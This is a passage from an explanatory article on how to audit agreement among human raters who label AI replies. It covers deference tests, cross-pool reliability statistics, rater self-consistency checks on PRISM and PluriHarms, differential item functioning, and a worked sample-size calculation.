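Another comparison helps separate learning from deference. Some raters see only how their colleagues voted, while others see only an anonymous reason for each side, with no hint of which side has more votes. If the votes alone change raters' answers about as much as the reasons do, most of the change is probably deference.

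Pay and review call for a random group that earns a flat fee and whose answers no reviewer can trace. Changing both at once tests the pressure as a whole, and a project that finds an effect can then vary them separately. The main worry is that people who face no penalty will also stop reading. Suppose 90 per cent of raters under normal review call a set of contested replies harmful, and 80 per cent of the flat-fee group do. If the flat-fee group contains a share c of people who click at random, carelessness alone would give

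0.9(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.8,

so c would have to be 25 per cent. Those people would also get half of the obvious replies wrong, adding 12.5 percentage points to the group's error rate on them. If errors on obvious replies rise by only one point, random clicking affects about 2 per cent of the group and explains less than one point of the fall. The rest would be dissent that the review process had suppressed.

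### Restored raters and fresh pools

If a project kept the labels of the raters it removed, it can add them back and recalculate agreement. Adding back the labels of raters who dissented lowers agreement mainly on contested replies, while adding back those of raters who clicked at random lowers it on obvious replies too. If the project deleted the labels, it can ask a random sample of the removed raters to judge a mix of contested and obvious replies.

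The choice of raters needs a new pool with the same guideline. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a statistic for comparing the old pool with the new one. It resembles Cohen's κ, but each pair of raters has one member from each pool:

κ_x = 1 − (disagreement on the same item) / (disagreement on items paired at random).

A low κ_x may simply mean that raters in both pools disagree among themselves. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the agreement within the pools:

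normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_X × κ_Y).

Here κ_X and κ_Y are the ordinary kappas of the two pools. A result near 1 means raters from different pools agree about as well as raters from the same pool.

They applied this to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion and cities | Within the first | Within the second | Between them | Normalised |
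|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Agreement on sadness was almost as high between cities as within them. On contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another more (0.64) than raters in either other city did, but their agreement with outsiders was no better than chance. A researcher who had worked only in Kuala Lumpur would have thought the task had gone well.

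The videos, platform and task template were the same everywhere, so Wong and colleagues attribute such differences to the raters. People in Kuala Lumpur may see contentment in different faces or understand the label differently, or this particular group may have developed its own convention. A second pool from Kuala Lumpur would help test whether the difference is common in the city, as a match with the first pool would indicate, or specific to the first pool, in which case the second might match Mexico City instead.

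The new pool can also be people the project has reason to trust, such as specialists or the researchers themselves. Wong and colleagues suggest having these trusted raters relabel a random subset. If members of the crowd agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, the crowd may have colluded, or its guideline may be too simple for the task.

### Asking the same people again

Agreement can survive a change of raters even if nobody in either pool has an opinion, provided that the wording pushes both pools the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose testing whether each rater holds a stable view. They describe four checks:

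- Repeat an item later. A rater who gives a very different answer may have had no opinion.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. A different answer suggests that the rater built a view on the spot from whatever stood out.
- Swap the order of two replies. A rater who picks the first one both times may not have compared them.
- Compare answers to different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. A rater with no coherent position across them may not have a settled view.

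Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies to their own messages. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

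The greeting is a convincing case of a rating without an opinion behind it, but similar pairs are not always identical. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same reply. In the other 70, the person was scoring a different reply and had good reason to give a different score. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on how pairs are counted. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs in PRISM, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent. If those pairs match only on the prompt, many may also involve different replies.

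Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, reply and model, and sorted them by probable cause. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be views constructed on the spot. Four looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. All 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, but this result is less informative because one criterion was whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content. They acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. Because they examined only inconsistent pairs, these counts don't measure how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats.

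The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and one prompt to be more harmful in each of the other four. Those four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 observations, so much of the 35.7 per cent consists of differences that the researchers expected. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7 per cent of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

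Even there, equivalence is debatable. One person scored two prompts 100 and 0, though both asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits. But the average scores were 80 and 65, so raters in general thought the prompt that mentions ignoring alarms was worse than the one that mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Whether that difference in wording should affect the score is a matter of judgement.

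#### What happened when the inconsistent raters left

To find out whether inconsistency affects majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent each rater was. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected in a random sample of the same size from all the prompts that rater had scored. A high ratio counts as inconsistency.

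The measure has a serious weakness, because PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same themes. Suppose a strict rater scores five privacy prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a lenient rater scores the same five 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and both give five harmless prompts a 0. Both raters are consistent and rank the prompts in the same order, yet the strict rater's ratio is 0.03 and the lenient rater's is 0.69. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and they describe inconsistent raters as systematically more permissive, but the formula may produce some of that link.

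PluriHarms reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of its 150 prompts. The appendix describes simulated panels of five raters, with a cutoff of 50 for "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half of the raters reversed the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent half therefore appears to have flipped 11.3 per cent of the labels. The published figure roughly matches the two counts added together, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent.

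Removing half the raters at random would also flip some labels. If the share of raters calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a random half of the 100 raters would reverse about 6 of the 150 majorities. More close calls would raise that number, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The filter probably changed some verdicts, but fewer than the headline result suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

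### Consistent raters who read the question differently

Consistency checks can't reveal that one group of raters interprets a word like "helpful" differently from the others. Test designers developed differential item functioning to check for a related problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, states the principle that people with the same standing on whatever the questions measure should answer an item alike, regardless of their group.

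For the landlord reply, an auditor could measure how strictly each rater judges a set of other replies, then compare tenants and landlords of equal strictness. The table shows two invented results for the share of raters who call the landlord reply harmful.

| | Lenient raters | Strict raters | Share of the group who are lenient | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading: tenants | 30% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
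| Same reading: landlords | 30% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Different reading: tenants | 45% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Different reading: landlords | 25% | 75% | 30% | 60% |

In the upper two rows, the groups differ by 20 points only because landlords are stricter in general. In the lower two, tenants and landlords seem to agree perfectly, but at equal strictness they are 20 points apart. Anyone who compared only the totals would therefore misjudge, in both cases, whether the groups read the reply differently.

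Someone needs to examine the content of a flagged item, because the flag alone doesn't prove bias. Tenants may read "harmful" as "harmful to the weaker party", or they may know more than landlords about how such disputes turn out. The check also needs other items that both groups read the same way. If tenants and landlords interpret the whole guideline differently, the measure of strictness is faulty too. People who share a reading sometimes don't belong to any group the project recorded, but the review covers methods that estimate hidden groups from the answers.

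Many rating tasks ask a single question, so there are no other answers to match people on. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the answers to that question and each person's group. Its author advises against using the method when several related items are available. It can't distinguish a group with more varied opinions from a group for whom the question is a less sensitive measure of opinion.

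None of these methods can detect a misreading that every group shares. To find one, a project has to ask raters what they meant. It can collect a short written reason with each label and have people who can't see the labels sort the reasons. Five raters may all call the landlord reply harmful, but three may do so because it reveals an address, one because it could start a feud, and one because the tone is rude.

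Raters may also invent a reason afterwards, so it helps to test the reasons by editing the reply. If the edited reply names the landlord but leaves out the address, the three raters who objected to the address should mostly change their answer, and the other two should not. The results would also predict how far the original agreement would extend to similar replies. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters for the most important datasets.

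### Matching the test to the cause

Few projects can afford every test, so it makes sense to start with the cause that the existing records make most likely.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result if the agreement is artificial | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or rules | Give random halves different reasonable guidelines | Agreement falls or the majority changes | The new wording asks another question |
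| Examples or suggestions | Hide or swap them for a random group | Raters agree within groups but less between them | Suggestions may correct real slips |
| Removal of raters | Restore the removed labels | Agreement falls mainly on contested items | Some of those removed were spammers |
| Choice of raters | Give a fresh pool the same guideline | Pools agree internally but not with each other | Pools understand the task differently |
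| Pay or review | Offer a random group flat pay and anonymity | More dissent on contested items only | Less effort |
| Discussion | Compare private labels before and after | Votes alone move people as much as reasons | Raters learn new facts |
| A shared label with different grounds | Collect reasons, then edit the item | Raters split when one ground disappears | Reasons invented afterwards |

### A worked audit

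Suppose 70 per cent of judgements under the current guideline call a set of contested replies harmful, and the company wants to know whether another wording would bring this down to 60. For a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, the number of judgements needed under each wording is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

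With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. The formula is for independent judgements, as if each came from a different person. If each rater judges ten replies and two judgements by the same rater correlate at 0.2, Kish's formula multiplies the requirement by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The company then needs about 990 judgements per wording, from 99 raters.

The audit needs at least 353 × 0.2, or about 71, raters per wording, however many replies each person judges. A company that relies on 20 prolific raters would have to hire more to run it.

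Ignoring this dependence makes small differences look more certain than they are. Kern and colleagues found that one layout produced 1.4 percentage points more hate-speech labels than another, and they report a t-statistic of 5.93, which would be very strong evidence. They note that their tests allow for many labels coming from one person. But even if all of the roughly 9,000 labels per layout had come from different people, a simple comparison would give a t of only about 2. Using the same tweets under both layouts makes the comparison more precise, but probably not three times as precise, so this difference is less certain than it looks.

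Suppose the company recruits 100 raters per wording and picks 100 contested replies. Each rater judges ten, so every reply gets ten judgements under each wording. The share of "harmful" labels is 70 per cent under the current guideline and 60 per cent under the new one. This ten-point fall has a margin of error of about seven points, so the wording very probably matters. But two quite different patterns could produce the fall, so the audit is not finished.

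| | Two raters, current wording | Two raters, new wording | One of each | Normalised κ_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 78% agree | 66% agree | 69% agree | 0.9 |
| Pattern 2 | 78% agree | 66% agree | 56% agree | 0.1 |

In both patterns, agreement drops by 12 points under the new wording, so some of the original agreement depended on the old wording. In the first pattern, raters rank the replies in nearly the same order under either guideline but apply a lower threshold for "harmful" under the current one. The company could keep using its labels to rank replies but stop quoting the 70 per cent as public opinion. In the second pattern, raters under the two guidelines object to almost unrelated sets of replies. The company would have to decide which guideline matches what it meant by "harmful" before using either set of labels.

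The auditor can estimate a margin of error for these agreement figures by repeatedly resampling the raters, keeping all of each rater's labels together, and recalculating the figures. At 50 cents per judgement, the 2,000 judgements would cost $1,000.

### Records, and the question of cost

An auditor can't restore a condition that nobody wrote down. The project needs to keep:

- every label as the rater first gave it, with a code for the rater, the time, and any later change;
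- every version of the guideline, with its dates, its examples and the answers that raters received to their questions;
- the labels of everyone it removed, with the date and the reason;
- the pay rules, including how speed, review and agreement with others affected what people earned.

For LLM judges, Reiter and colleagues would add the model and its version, the prompt, the number of items per prompt, any request for confidence scores, the temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) and the date. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping recordings or detailed notes of the meetings where researchers settle hard cases.

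Projects often lose this information, which is one reason Fleisig and colleagues could test spam filters on only two of the 22 datasets they considered. Keeping the column takes almost no effort, but a project that discards it has to find the same people again to replace it.

A company that needs labels next week may reasonably object to paying twice to have the same replies labelled. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that their most thorough programme, with retests, rewordings and interviews, adds an overhead of 50 per cent or more. That would be excessive for routine work, and for labels that only apply a company's own policy, it would mostly produce information that nobody needed.

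Repeating a small subset of items is much cheaper. In their example, five raters supply 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, and repeating 5 per cent of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. Twenty repeats are too few to rank individuals, because a rater whose true self-consistency is 75 per cent could easily score anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent. But pooling all 500 repeats would give a margin of error of about four points, which is precise enough to detect that raters who agree with each other on 88 per cent of replies repeat their own answers only 75 per cent of the time.
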